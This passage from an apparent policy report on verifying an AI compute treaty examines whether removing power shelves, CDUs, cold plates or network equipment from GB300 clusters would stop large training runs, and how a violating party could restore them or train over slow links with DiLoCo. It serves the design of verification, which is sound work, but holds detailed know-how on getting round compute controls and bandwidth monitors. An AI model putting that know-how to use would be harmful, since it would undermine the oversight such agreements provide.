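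But NVIDIA has also made the power racks easy to do without. A shelf inside the compute rack converts the incoming 800 volts to 54 volts, which is still the voltage the rack distributes to its trays. NVIDIA has another Vera Rubin shelf that converts alternating current directly to 54 volts. A party whose power racks were in storage could install those shelves and connect them to the building's ordinary supply. To prevent this, an agreement would have to remove the converter shelves from the compute racks and control the supply of both kinds of shelf.

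Later designs would move the conversion further away. Huntington and Tu describe power centres of up to 2 megawatts at the end of each row, which would arrive in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. They also describe outdoor power blocks of about 4.8 megawatts, built in containers at a factory. A 100,000-GPU cluster would need about 40 of these blocks, plus spares, if its racks used as much power as GB300 racks. The blocks would be far more practical to remove than a substation transformer, and satellites could confirm their removal. Removing them need not affect the cooling either, since NVIDIA intends the 800-volt system for GPU racks first and expects alternating current to remain in use alongside it.

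Eventually the compute racks themselves would run on 800 volts. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a future rack called Kyber that converts 800 volts to 12 beside the GPU. The rack would no longer need 54-volt shelves, and the converter would be about as hard to separate from the GPU as today's voltage regulators. Inspectors would have to choose between removing cables and removing the large equipment outside the rack. An intermediate generation still runs on 54 volts but has liquid-cooled power shelves, which technicians would presumably have to drain before storing.

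### Could other supplies do the job?

A cluster without its power supplies still has accelerators, networks and cooling, so the owner would only need another source of 50-volt direct current. Several manufacturers make power shelves that could provide it. Lenovo offers GB300 shelves from Delta and Liteon, and Flex (2025) advertises its own. All three provide 33 kilowatts at 50 volts from six 5.5-kilowatt supplies. Vertiv specifies its shelves by the name of a standard from the Open Compute Project, which publishes hardware designs that any company can build.

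NVIDIA tells customers to fit only replacements that it has supplied, but its procedure has no step that pairs a new supply with a particular rack. The features that a substitute would have to match are mostly ordinary:

| Feature | In a GB300 rack | What a substitute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Three-phase power at 346 to 480 volts | A normal industrial connection |
| Output | 50 volts; the trays accept 47.5 to 51.5 | Accurate voltage control |
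| Busbar connection | A clip from BizLink or Amphenol | The same clip, or a heavy cable clamped to the copper |
| Load sharing | Supplies balance the current among themselves | Units of one type, designed to run in parallel |
| Control | Status reports over a network cable | Probably nothing |
| Power smoothing | 65 joules of storage per GPU | Nothing, if the power source tolerates the swings |

Telephone exchanges have long run on 48-volt direct current, and many of their power converters can be adjusted to supply 50 volts. Technicians could stand these converters next to the rack and connect them with thick cables, so they would not have to fit inside the shelf.

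The busbar would complicate this. A rack drawing 135 kilowatts at 50 volts takes 2,700 amps, nearly twice Lenovo's 1,400-amp rating for the busbar. The original design presumably stays within this limit because it has power shelves at both the top and the bottom, so no single stretch of metal carries all the current. An improvised supply clamped to one end could run only about half the rack. Engineers could solve this by connecting supplies at both ends, but a mistake at these currents could melt a connector or start a fire next to millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

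The control signals are less of an obstacle. A management module in each shelf reports the power supplies' condition through Redfish, a standard interface for monitoring servers. According to NVIDIA's service manual, the supplies keep working while a technician replaces this module, so they can deliver power without it. An operator might have to change the monitoring software if it shut down trays when reports were missing, but the owner controls that software.

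Smoothing power demand is the most distinctive feature of GB300 power supplies. GPUs in a training job work in step, so their power consumption rises and falls together. Capacitors in the supplies charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high, which cut peak demand on the grid by 30 per cent in NVIDIA's tests. But the racks do not depend on this smoothing. NVIDIA states that the trays and busbar tolerate the fluctuations, and it ran the comparison on a GB200 rack whose original supplies lacked the new energy storage. A party using generic supplies would pass the swings on to the grid or its generators, which could be a serious problem for 190 megawatts of GPUs but much less so for a single block.

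Compatibility between generations is less certain. The GB200 shelf from Flex (2025) has the same power and voltage as its GB300 shelf but is almost 5 centimetres deeper, so it might not fit without changes. NVIDIA also plans to offer the power supplies with energy storage for GB200 racks, which suggests the electrical differences are small.

Operators of eight-GPU servers have even more ways to work around the removal of power distribution. One version of the DGX B300 draws from a busbar and another has its own alternating-current power supplies, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The older DGX H100 runs on 200 to 240 volts, which NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* describes as suitable for use worldwide. Its power supplies have to fit the server, but almost any data centre could power them.

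The number of substitute power supplies a party needs depends on how much of the cluster it wants to restart. Running all 100,000 GPUs at normal power would take about 35,000 supplies of the GB300 type, an order that manufacturers could report to an inspectorate. The reference block needs 200, which would take up less than half a cubic metre and fit in a small van.

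## Can the cooling be removed?

Technicians can remove nearly all of the cooling equipment intact, and accelerators need cooling almost as urgently as electricity. When coolant stops flowing through a rack at full load, its chips probably start to slow down automatically within a minute. But most of the equipment is ordinary industrial machinery, so a party could buy, hire or improvise replacements. Liquid cooling also makes other parts harder to store, because workers have to drain every liquid-cooled tray before storage and refill it afterwards without trapping air.

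### From the chip to the outdoors

In an air-cooled server, each GPU has a heat sink, a block of metal with fins. Fans blow air through the fins and out of the back of the server, and air handlers cool the room, usually with cold water from elsewhere in the building. The fans are easy to remove. In Dell's instructions for an eight-GPU server, the technician presses a latch and pulls each GPU fan module out by hand. But fans are cheap, and a party without the originals could probably force enough air through the server with industrial blowers.

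In a GB300 rack, cold plates do the same job with liquid. *Liquid Cooling Cold Plates* (2025) compares a cold plate to a heat sink with channels of fluid between its fins. The quick connectors between the trays and the manifolds have valves that close when a tray slides out. Hoses carry the warmed coolant from the manifolds to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), which transfers the heat to the building's water.

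The building water then has to release the heat outdoors. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from an association of heating and cooling engineers, lists the usual equipment: chillers (large refrigeration machines), cooling towers (which evaporate some of the water) and dry coolers (radiators with fans). NVIDIA says its liquid-cooled racks work with fairly warm water, so sites in many climates need little or no help from chillers.

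Cold plates usually cover only the hottest chips. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that these chips produce 70 to 80 per cent of a server's heat. The GB200 rack is close to that. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives its maximum heat output as 1,200 watts per GPU and 300 watts per host processor:

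4 × 1,200 + 2 × 300 = 5,400 watts per compute tray

18 trays × 5,400 watts ≈ 97 kilowatts per rack

That is about 80 per cent of the rack's 120 kilowatts, before counting the liquid-cooled NVLink switches. Air carries away most of the rest.

### How soon a chip overheats

To prevent damage, a chip that gets too hot throttles, automatically cutting its power and running more slowly. If it keeps heating up, it shuts down.

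ASHRAE reports that liquid-cooled servers at full load throttled about 30 seconds after losing their coolant flow. Air-cooled data centres typically have at least one minute, and often several, before servers have to slow down. The 30-second figure comes from servers rated at up to 160 watts, so a modern GPU may have even less time. Suppose that a 1,400-watt GPU and its cold plate can together absorb as much heat as a kilogram of copper, which takes 385 joules to warm by one degree:

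1,400 watts ÷ 385 joules per degree ≈ 3.6 °C per second

At that rate, the GPU would go from 45 to 85 °C in about 11 seconds. This is a rough estimate, and better numbers may be coming. In ASHRAE Journal's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 3* (2026), a podcast recorded in February, the engineer David Quirk said ASHRAE had recently awarded the research project. In that project, either throttling or a chip temperature of 85 °C will count as a failure.

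Throttling may not fully protect the hardware. According to DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, ASHRAE also worries that sudden temperature spikes could damage components. Powering off the racks before closing a coolant valve is therefore safer.

### Which stages come off

The table assumes that each rack in the reference block has its own CDU. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) describes such a unit, with a capacity of 250 kilowatts and two hot-swappable pumps. Many large sites use fewer, bigger CDUs that each serve several racks.

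| Part | Number for the block | What else loses cooling | How it comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | On every GPU and host processor | Nothing | Trained technician opens the tray |
| Quick connectors | 432 on trays, 432 on manifolds | Nothing | Stay on the tray or manifold |
| Rack hoses | 32 | Nothing | Technician closes a valve and detaches them |
| Manifolds | 16 | Nothing | After workers empty the rack |
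| CDU pumps | 16 | Nothing | Swap out while the CDU runs |
| CDUs | 8 | Nothing | Technicians drain them and disconnect pipes and power |
| Chillers, towers or dry coolers | Shared with the site | Probably the rest of the building | Cranes and lorries |

**Cold plates.** In a GB300 rack, a technician has to take out the compute tray and open it to reach the cold plates, so it would be simpler to store the whole tray. In a liquid-cooled eight-GPU server, an agreement could in principle require removing the plates and leaving the GPUs in place. Lenovo's *Remove the rear B200 GPU cold plate module* describes the procedure for four of the eight GPUs. The technician first takes out the fan cage, the host processors and the power unit, then loosens the sixteen screws that hold the plates down, in a set order so that the plates do not tilt.

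A film between each plate and its GPU melts when warm and fills the tiny gaps between the two surfaces. The film can stick so firmly that the plate has a built-in screw for pushing it off the GPU. Lenovo recommends wiping the film away with alcohol while it is still liquid, without touching the extremely delicate components around the die. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU Water Loop Service Guide*, for H100 and H200 servers, forbids reusing the film or the putty pads that cover nearby components. It also warns that the GPUs will throttle for a short time after refitting, while the new film settles.

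The films and pads have expiry dates, so a custodian who stored a set with the cold plates might have to replace it before the plates were reinstalled. This would hardly delay a party that had already bought fresh ones, and ordinary thermal paste might work for a while. Removing and reinstalling the plates would also require a technician to clean every GPU die twice, which risks damaging the accelerators that separation is supposed to preserve.

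Removing a manifold is even more work than removing a busbar. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* requires trained technicians to take out every tray, switch and power shelf, and then the cable cartridges. They disconnect the hoses, blow compressed air through the manifold for about ten minutes to drain it, and undo more than 100 screws. To refit it, they tighten the screws to set torques and pump in coolant with a vent open at the top, which takes 10 to 20 minutes according to Lenovo's *Install a manifold to the rack*. They then have to put every tray back in.

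The coolant flow is much easier to cut at the hoses at the bottom of the rack. A technician turns a valve on each hose and detaches the hose. Each rack has four hoses, so a crew could isolate the whole reference block by detaching 32. However, replacement hoses and fittings would be easy to get.

CDUs are probably the most practical cooling equipment to remove. They stand outside the compute trays and serve only liquid-cooled equipment, and removing them stops the coolant flow completely. Inspectors could instead take only the 16 pumps, which are fewer than almost any other part whose removal would stop the block. They would have to take both pumps from each CDU, because a CDU with two pumps can keep running on one while a technician replaces the other. ASHRAE notes that in earlier studies a complete loss of pumping affected throttling far more than a partial loss.

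As with power supplies, removal has to account for spare capacity. The block's racks draw about 1,080 kilowatts, so five of its eight 250-kilowatt CDUs could handle all of their heat. If the operator could connect the racks to a shared loop, they could all keep running after three CDUs were taken.

**Outdoor equipment.** As with transformers, satellite images could show that chillers and cooling towers had been removed. But removing them would probably also stop the air conditioning for the rest of the building. They may not be essential in cool weather, and many sites have other outdoor equipment that could take over some of the load.

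### Draining a tray and bringing it back

Any agreement that stores compute trays or NVLink switch trays has to deal with the coolant inside them. Lenovo's procedure is written for trays going away for repair, but inspectors could use the same steps for storage:

| Step | What the technician does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | Opens a valve on one connector and blows air at 25 pounds per square inch into the other for about five minutes | Spills, and damage from frozen coolant |
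| Charge | Flushes the tray with nitrogen for at least five seconds, then fills it to 25 pounds per square inch | Corrosion from damp air |
| Cap | Covers both coolant connectors | Dirt in the channels |
| Check | Compares the pressure with the reading on the tag | Putting a leaking tray into the rack |
| Vent | Releases the nitrogen slowly through a valve | A sudden burst of gas or leftover liquid |
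| Refill | Pumps in coolant until no bubbles come out | Air reaching the rack |
| Pulse | Shuts the outlet for about two seconds and reopens it, three to five times | Bubbles that cling inside the channels |
| Refit | Inspects the connectors and slides the tray in | Leaks and bent contacts |

Lenovo tells technicians to go straight from draining the coolant to using dry nitrogen, presumably because compressed air pushes out most of the coolant but leaves a damp film and plenty of oxygen. Yaroch and Miller explain in *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft for the Open Compute Project, that the metal is normally protected by corrosion inhibitors in the coolant and by the closed loop, which lets in very little oxygen. The usual coolant is about a quarter propylene glycol, which is enough to stop microbes from multiplying. Draining the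 coolant removes most of this protection, and the dry nitrogen replaces it.

Draining also matters because the usual coolant freezes at about −10 to −13 °C, and an unheated warehouse can get colder than that in winter.

The nitrogen pressure falls over time, and Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* suggests recording each reading to learn the normal rate of loss. Lenovo treats the check as optional, but a custodian should probably do it regularly and top up any tray that runs low. The records would also help inspectors who use the pressure to detect tampering.

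Preparing the trays is slow mainly because there are so many. The reference block has 216 compute and NVLink switch trays, so five minutes of compressed air for each takes 18 hours in total. The 37,500 trays in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take more than 3,000 hours, though a crew with 20 compressors could finish in about a week of round-the-clock work.

If an agreement requires removing only the CDUs, the trays can stay in their racks, but the owner has to maintain a cooling loop in which the coolant no longer circulates. Yaroch and Miller recommend filters that clean the whole volume of coolant at least once a day, but filtering stops when the pumps stop. Dirt could settle in the loop, and inhibitors might need topping up. The owner could drain the racks and fill them with nitrogen, or inspectors could bring in a small pump every few months to circulate the coolant.

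### Leaks and other faults after refitting

Every time a tray goes back into a rack, two quick connectors have to seal. Refitting all the compute and switch trays would mean resealing 432 pairs in the reference block and 75,000 in a 100,000-GPU cluster. If one pair in a thousand leaked, a rate chosen only for illustration, the block would probably have no leaks or one, and the larger cluster about 75. Lenovo's racks have a drip tray at the bottom, but a leak higher up could still wet expensive electronics.

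Old connectors can leak, as they did on the Cheyenne supercomputer in Wyoming. The US government auctioned it in 2024 with "faulty quick disconnects causing water spray", according to the notice quoted in DCD's *US government puts retired Cheyenne supercomputer up for auction*. The operators had decided that fixing the connectors was not worth the cost and downtime in the machine's last six months. About 1 per cent of its nodes failed in that time, mostly because of memory errors, and nobody repaired them. The machine sold for $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*.

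Cheyenne had already run past its planned retirement in 2021 when its connectors failed. The notice does not establish how often they leaked, or whether removing and refitting parts had worn them out. The case still suggests that, under an agreement lasting many years, a cluster's owners might get it back with degraded seals.

New equipment can also leak. TweakTown, relaying the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported leaks in early GB200 racks and linked them to outsourced manifolds, quick connectors and hoses. The manufacturers found these leaks before mass production, so the problem was with new parts, not refitting. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, however, an executive at NTT Global Data Centers said its deployments had not had any major failures. NTT has nearly 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity, about the size of a 100,000-GPU cluster, but it sells data-centre space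 and so has an interest in reporting that its cooling is reliable.

Some systems avoid most of this danger by keeping the coolant below atmospheric pressure. In the Attaway supercomputer, described by NREL, a punctured hose sucks air in instead of spraying water out. This would protect the electronics during refitting, but operators would then have to remove the air from the cooling loop.

Air causes trouble in ordinary loops too. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarises a May 2026 ASHRAE bulletin. Bubbles reduce heat transfer, damage pumps and speed up corrosion. They can appear weeks after start-up, because warm coolant releases dissolved gas most readily and a loop may reach full temperature only under heavy load. The bulletin also warns of other delayed faults, such as rust particles that clog the fine channels in cold plates, and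 of pressure surges when workers connect or disconnect equipment.

A party that wants to break an agreement can risk these faults more readily than an owner who wants years of service from a cluster. On the H100 assumptions used earlier, the reference block needs about 20 days to reach the draft treaty's training limit, so it could finish before much corrosion had set in. Trapped air is the fault most likely to stop the training, since a GPU with a bubble in its cold plate can overheat almost at once.

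### Would draining the coolant be enough?

An agreement could leave all the equipment in place and drain the coolant. This would stop the racks, cost little and leave no removed parts for a rival to guard, but it would be easy to reverse.

The amount of coolant is small. Lenovo has technicians bring 5-litre containers to drain a tray and 30-litre containers to drain a manifold. If those are large enough to hold everything that comes out, a rack's trays and manifolds hold at most:

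27 trays × 5 litres + 2 manifolds × 30 litres = 195 litres

The racks in the reference block would then need less than 1,600 litres, or eight standard drums, plus whatever the CDUs and pipes hold. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need around nine road tankers for its racks. Justin Seter, the host of the ASHRAE Journal podcast, said in February 2026 that American producers could not make enough of the usual glycol coolant and that prices and delivery times were rising. The shortage might delay a large order, but Lenovo also approves a coolant of deionised water with an antimicrobial agent. In an emergency, purified water alone would probably work for a few weeks.

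Refilling the system takes longer than buying the coolant. Quirk said removing the air from a large new system can take days or even weeks, and that any air left behind could "roast some servers". A party could shorten this by refilling only part of the cluster. It could also fill the loop under vacuum, which removes air faster. However, the glycol and water can partly separate, so the ASHRAE bulletin recommends laboratory tests afterwards.

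Draining therefore works better alongside removing the CDUs than instead of it. A party would have to find new pumps and then spend time refilling the racks. However, honest owners would face the same work, and any rack that was not properly dried and filled with nitrogen could corrode while drained.

### Bringing in other cooling

Chemical plants, breweries and office buildings use equipment similar to a CDU. A competent engineering firm could probably build a working substitute for one block in weeks, though it would have to match the flow and pressure that the racks need and keep the coolant very clean. A party that planned ahead could more simply keep spare CDUs, which would look much like equipment for any other liquid-cooled data centre.

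Replacing the outdoor equipment is also easy on a small scale. If the CDUs were still in place, a party could pump river water through the building side of their heat exchangers. Water takes about 4.2 kilojoules per litre to warm by one degree, so if it warmed by 10 °C on the way through, the reference block would need:

1,080 kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 26 litres per second

A single fire engine can typically pump more than that. Hire companies also supply chillers on trailers, and one or two large chillers could cool the block.

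A party without building water could use a liquid-to-air CDU, which blows the heat into the room. Supermicro offers these for GB200 racks in 180- and 240-kilowatt versions, and either could handle a GB300 rack. Dustin Demetriou, an IBM engineer on the podcast, considers this stopgap obsolete because the newest racks would need too much airflow. It might still work for eight GB300 racks. Quirk puts the average cloud rack at 10 kilowatts, so the block would produce as much heat as about 108 of them. A medium-sized ordinary data hall could have enough air conditioning for that.

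Cooling 100,000 GPUs would be much harder to improvise. At the same 10 °C rise, they would need about 4.5 cubic metres of river water per second, and pumps and pipes large enough to carry it. New chillers typically take 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Seter, and it would be difficult to rent enough of them for almost 190 megawatts quickly or in secret. Dry coolers would take up a lot of space outdoors, where satellites could see them. Removing the outdoor equipment could therefore delay the restart of a whole cluster for months, but it would do little to stop a party that only wanted to restart a few racks.

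## What can accelerators still do when a part is missing?

Accelerators can do nothing without power or cooling, but if they lose only part of their network, they can keep running in smaller groups. These groups cannot easily work together on one large model. The difference matters because an agreement may be meant to stop the training of new models without shutting down the AI services people already use.

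Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for users, and it needs little traffic between racks. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further, usually takes far less computation than training a new one. A small group of accelerators can often do both. Given enough time, it can also train new models, and researchers have become better at training one model across groups connected only by slow links.

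### How large a group remains

Removing only the spine switches is the mildest measure. Unless the operator turns some of the leaf switches into new spines, the largest groups of GPUs still connected to each other are single racks in NVIDIA's large GB200 design and probably pairs of racks (144 GPUs) in the reference block.

Removing the whole scale-out network, or just the transceivers in its adapters, leaves every rack on its own. A single rack still has enough memory for very large models:

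72 GPUs × 288 gigabytes ≈ 20.7 terabytes of HBM

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), takes up about 0.67 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a rack could hold many copies. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the model, its gradients and the training software's running records. That comes to 10.7 terabytes for DeepSeek-R1, which also fits in a rack. An isolated rack can therefore serve, fine-tune or train models this big, but training a new one would be slow.

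If the NVLink switch trays are removed but the scale-out network stays, every GPU can still reach all the others, only more slowly. This would hurt fast serving of very large models, because the GPUs that share such a model exchange data many times for each word. Training would also slow down, but it could still use the whole cluster. Removing the trays is therefore a poor choice for an agreement meant to permit serving and prevent training.

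It is also uncertain whether GB300 compute trays would work normally without their NVLink switches. On NVIDIA's earlier servers with such switches, GPU programs usually fail to start until a management service has set up the switches, although the driver has a setting that turns NVLink off. If GB300 software behaves the same way, the operator would only have to change that setting to run the trays without the switches. Inspectors could check this by testing one rack.

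If both networks are removed, the largest group of GPUs that can still work together is probably the four in a compute tray, which could pass data through their host processors. Together they have about 1.15 terabytes of HBM, enough to serve DeepSeek-R1 but far too little to train all of its parameters.

Without power or cooling, no group of accelerators can work, but the models would survive on storage drives, so the operator would not have to train them again.

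### What one rack could train

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 51,000 GB200 racks would have a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Dividing gives the speed of one rack:

2 × 10^22 ÷ 51,000 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that speed, an isolated rack would take about ten months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. It would take about 40 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

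Both times are too short because they use a rounded peak speed, based on a rating of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second per rack for 8-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros. In real training runs, GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 30 per cent of peak speed, and the runs in its database range from 17 to 55 per cent. At 30 per cent, a rack performs about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so the smaller run would take nearly three years and the larger one about 147 years.

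The same assumptions give times for other groups:

| Connected group | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray, 4 GPUs | 5 years | 53 years | 2,600 years |
| One rack, 72 GPUs | 3.5 months | 3 years | 147 years |
| Two racks, 144 GPUs | 54 days | 18 months | 73 years |
| Reference block, 576 GPUs | 13 days | 4.4 months | 18 years |
| Large cluster, 100,000 GPUs | 2 hours | 19 hours | 39 days |

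These figures use GB200 speeds, but GB300 racks are about as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Training in 4-bit arithmetic could be faster, at some risk to the model's quality.

Isolating the racks would therefore prevent a training run the size of Grok 4's, but it would not enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A single rack could pass that limit in about three months, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has nearly 1,400 racks that could each do so separately. Inspectors still on site would have months to notice. If the government has expelled them, other countries would have a few months to respond instead of a few hours.

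Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one rack about 14 months. Their draft requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which one rack could reach in about 26 hours. A cluster split into racks would therefore remain very useful for research experiments. That usefulness matters for breakout time if a party still has to work out what to train.

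Fine-tuning is easier still. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe turning a 72-billion-parameter model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 14.8 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

One rack could do that in about 16 hours. No removal of network equipment between racks would prevent it.

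Removing part of a cluster's power equipment also has a different effect from removing part of its network. Suppose inspectors took the power supplies from 90 per cent of the racks in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs but left the network intact. The remaining 10,000 GPUs could still train together and would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days. If inspectors instead disconnected every rack from the others, all 100,000 GPUs could keep running, but no rack could finish that run on its own in under three years.

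### Why training needs the network

Operators usually train one model on many racks by giving each rack, or group of racks, its own copy of the model. Each copy processes different data and so produces different gradients. The racks then have to average these gradients before the next step, or the copies' weights would diverge.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic this creates. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the project. Their example is a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with one gradient per parameter, two bytes per gradient and a training step every 10 seconds:

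671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes per step

1.34 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 134 gigabytes per second in each direction

They round this to 10^11 bytes per second for each node, meaning a group of GPUs that holds one copy.

Serving is different because the copies have no need to communicate with one another. Each one receives text from users and returns text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token:

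72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second

Rounding this to 10^6 bytes per second gives a gap of about 100,000 to one. Both figures are approximate because step times vary and tokens compress well, but no plausible correction would close the gap for standard training.

By this estimate, a party could train with about 2 per cent of the original bandwidth if it could spread the exchange of gradients evenly over each step. The 72 adapters in a GB300 rack can together send 7.2 terabytes per second, more than 50 times the 134 gigabytes per second in the example. Clusters have this much capacity because gradients travel in bursts, and because operators often split a single copy of a model across racks, which creates more traffic. Even the BlueField-3 storage adapters have nearly seven times the bandwidth the party would need. Inspectors who remove most of the network may therefore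 achieve very little.

### Slow links and fixed sets

An agreement could allow only slow links between groups of chips instead of cutting every link. Kulp and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Fixed Set," a small number of chips with fast links to each other that an operator cannot easily connect to any other chips. One set can serve a large model, but many sets together cannot train one efficiently.

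Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth that sets of 128 H100s would need to train or serve Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Standard training would need 131 gigabytes per second in and out of each set, while serving would need about 85 kilobytes per second. They assume that better methods could make exchanges a hundred times less frequent and a hundred times smaller, which would reduce the training requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second to make even this training about a hundred times slower.

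Another option is to split the model itself, with each set holding different layers. Under the 1-megabit limit, a chain of 128 sets could process only 12.5 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

Loading the Llama model through a link with this limit would take about 75 days, so operators would sometimes need a faster connection, and inspectors would have to monitor what came through it. Scher and Thiergart present their number as an illustration, and it is already too low for newer hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for a 72-GPU node, which is 11 times the limit, though compressing the text could make up much of the difference. As GPUs get faster, serving needs more bandwidth and low-communication training needs less, so the gap between them narrows.

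Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator can easily reverse such limits by changing the network equipment. Storing the fast switches and transceivers elsewhere would slow the reversal, and the racks would keep a slow connection for serving.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported an experiment on the difference in traffic between training and serving. They used two servers with two A100s each, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The GPUs had no NVLink, so the experiment also confirms that GPUs can train without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and a smaller model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They served one model each for text, images and video.

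Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second while serving text. Generating images came closer to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes at one request every two seconds. A full rack generating images could easily exceed that limit, so any real limit would have to depend on the size of the group and the work it does.

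The researchers also tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of accelerators exchange updates only occasionally. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which were still clearly distinguishable from serving traffic.

A monitor that only raises an alarm depends on someone responding to it, whereas a hard limit slows the training itself. At 1 megabyte per second, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send. Judging by its traffic, the standard run lasted around an hour and a half, so the limit would have made the DiLoCo run roughly 20 times as long. This slowdown is substantial, but smaller than the hundredfold one Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect from a reasonable limit.

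The experiment also used only four GPUs, far fewer than a training cluster has. The models fitted on one or two GPUs, so the experiment did not test serving a model too large for one node. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where an average developer could falsify its reports. It took a reading only every 15 seconds.

The most important gap is that Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. One rack could update the model while hundreds of others made attempts and sent back the text. That rack would have to send the updated model to the others, which would take almost eight days for all of DeepSeek-R1 at 1 megabyte per second. But a method called LoRA, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test, trains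 only a small set of added parameters. If these were one-hundredth the size of the model, sending them would take about two hours. Slow links may therefore hinder reinforcement learning much less than they hinder training a new model from scratch.

### Training one model over slow links

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, works in rounds:

1. every group starts with the same copy of the model;
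2. each group trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500;
3. each group calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting copy;
4. the groups average these changes, apply the result to the starting copy, and begin again.

If the groups exchange data once every 500 steps instead of at every step, total traffic falls by about 500 times. For the DeepSeek-R1 example, it falls from 134 gigabytes per second to an average of about 270 megabytes, or 2.1 gigabits, per second. Three of the reference block's one-gigabit management cables could carry that much. These cables are too slow for standard training, but inspectors who leave them in place would need to limit the traffic on them. (Many probably lead only to small control computers, so the operator might have to rewire them.)

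The groups' copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for the method's low traffic. In Google's own tests, the effect has been small. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with training split across eight groups using a newer version of DiLoCo. The largest models compared, with 9 billion parameters each, averaged 68.0 per cent on text benchmarks with DiLoCo and 67.8 per cent without it.

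The newer version splits the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, which avoids large bursts of traffic. It also lets the other groups continue when one fails. Douillard and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with compressed updates needed 0.84. An inspector looking for bursts might miss this steadier traffic, but a hard bandwidth limit would still slow it.

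Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators spread across the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Google DeepMind, 2026). The run was about as fast as one with all the groups in the same data centre, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a planned large run would reserve more bandwidth.

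Covenant-72B is a much larger model, and its developers trained it over the public internet. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, most of them probably with eight B200 GPUs each. Each group alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for an average of 70 seconds, so its GPUs were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. Downloads were limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a set of chips to join a distributed run. They suggested metal enclosures to block hidden radio links.

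Lidin and colleagues had groups exchange updates only every 30 steps and compress them by more than 146 times, so each group sent about 4,400 times less data than it would by sending full gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart had allowed for a reduction of 10,000 times as a safety margin for future methods. For data sent, about half of that margin is already used, although each group also has to download every other group's updates.

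Training over slow links still produced a usable model. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison is loose because the models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Scale is the weak point of this evidence. Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind, and the rule of thumb gives its total:

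6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

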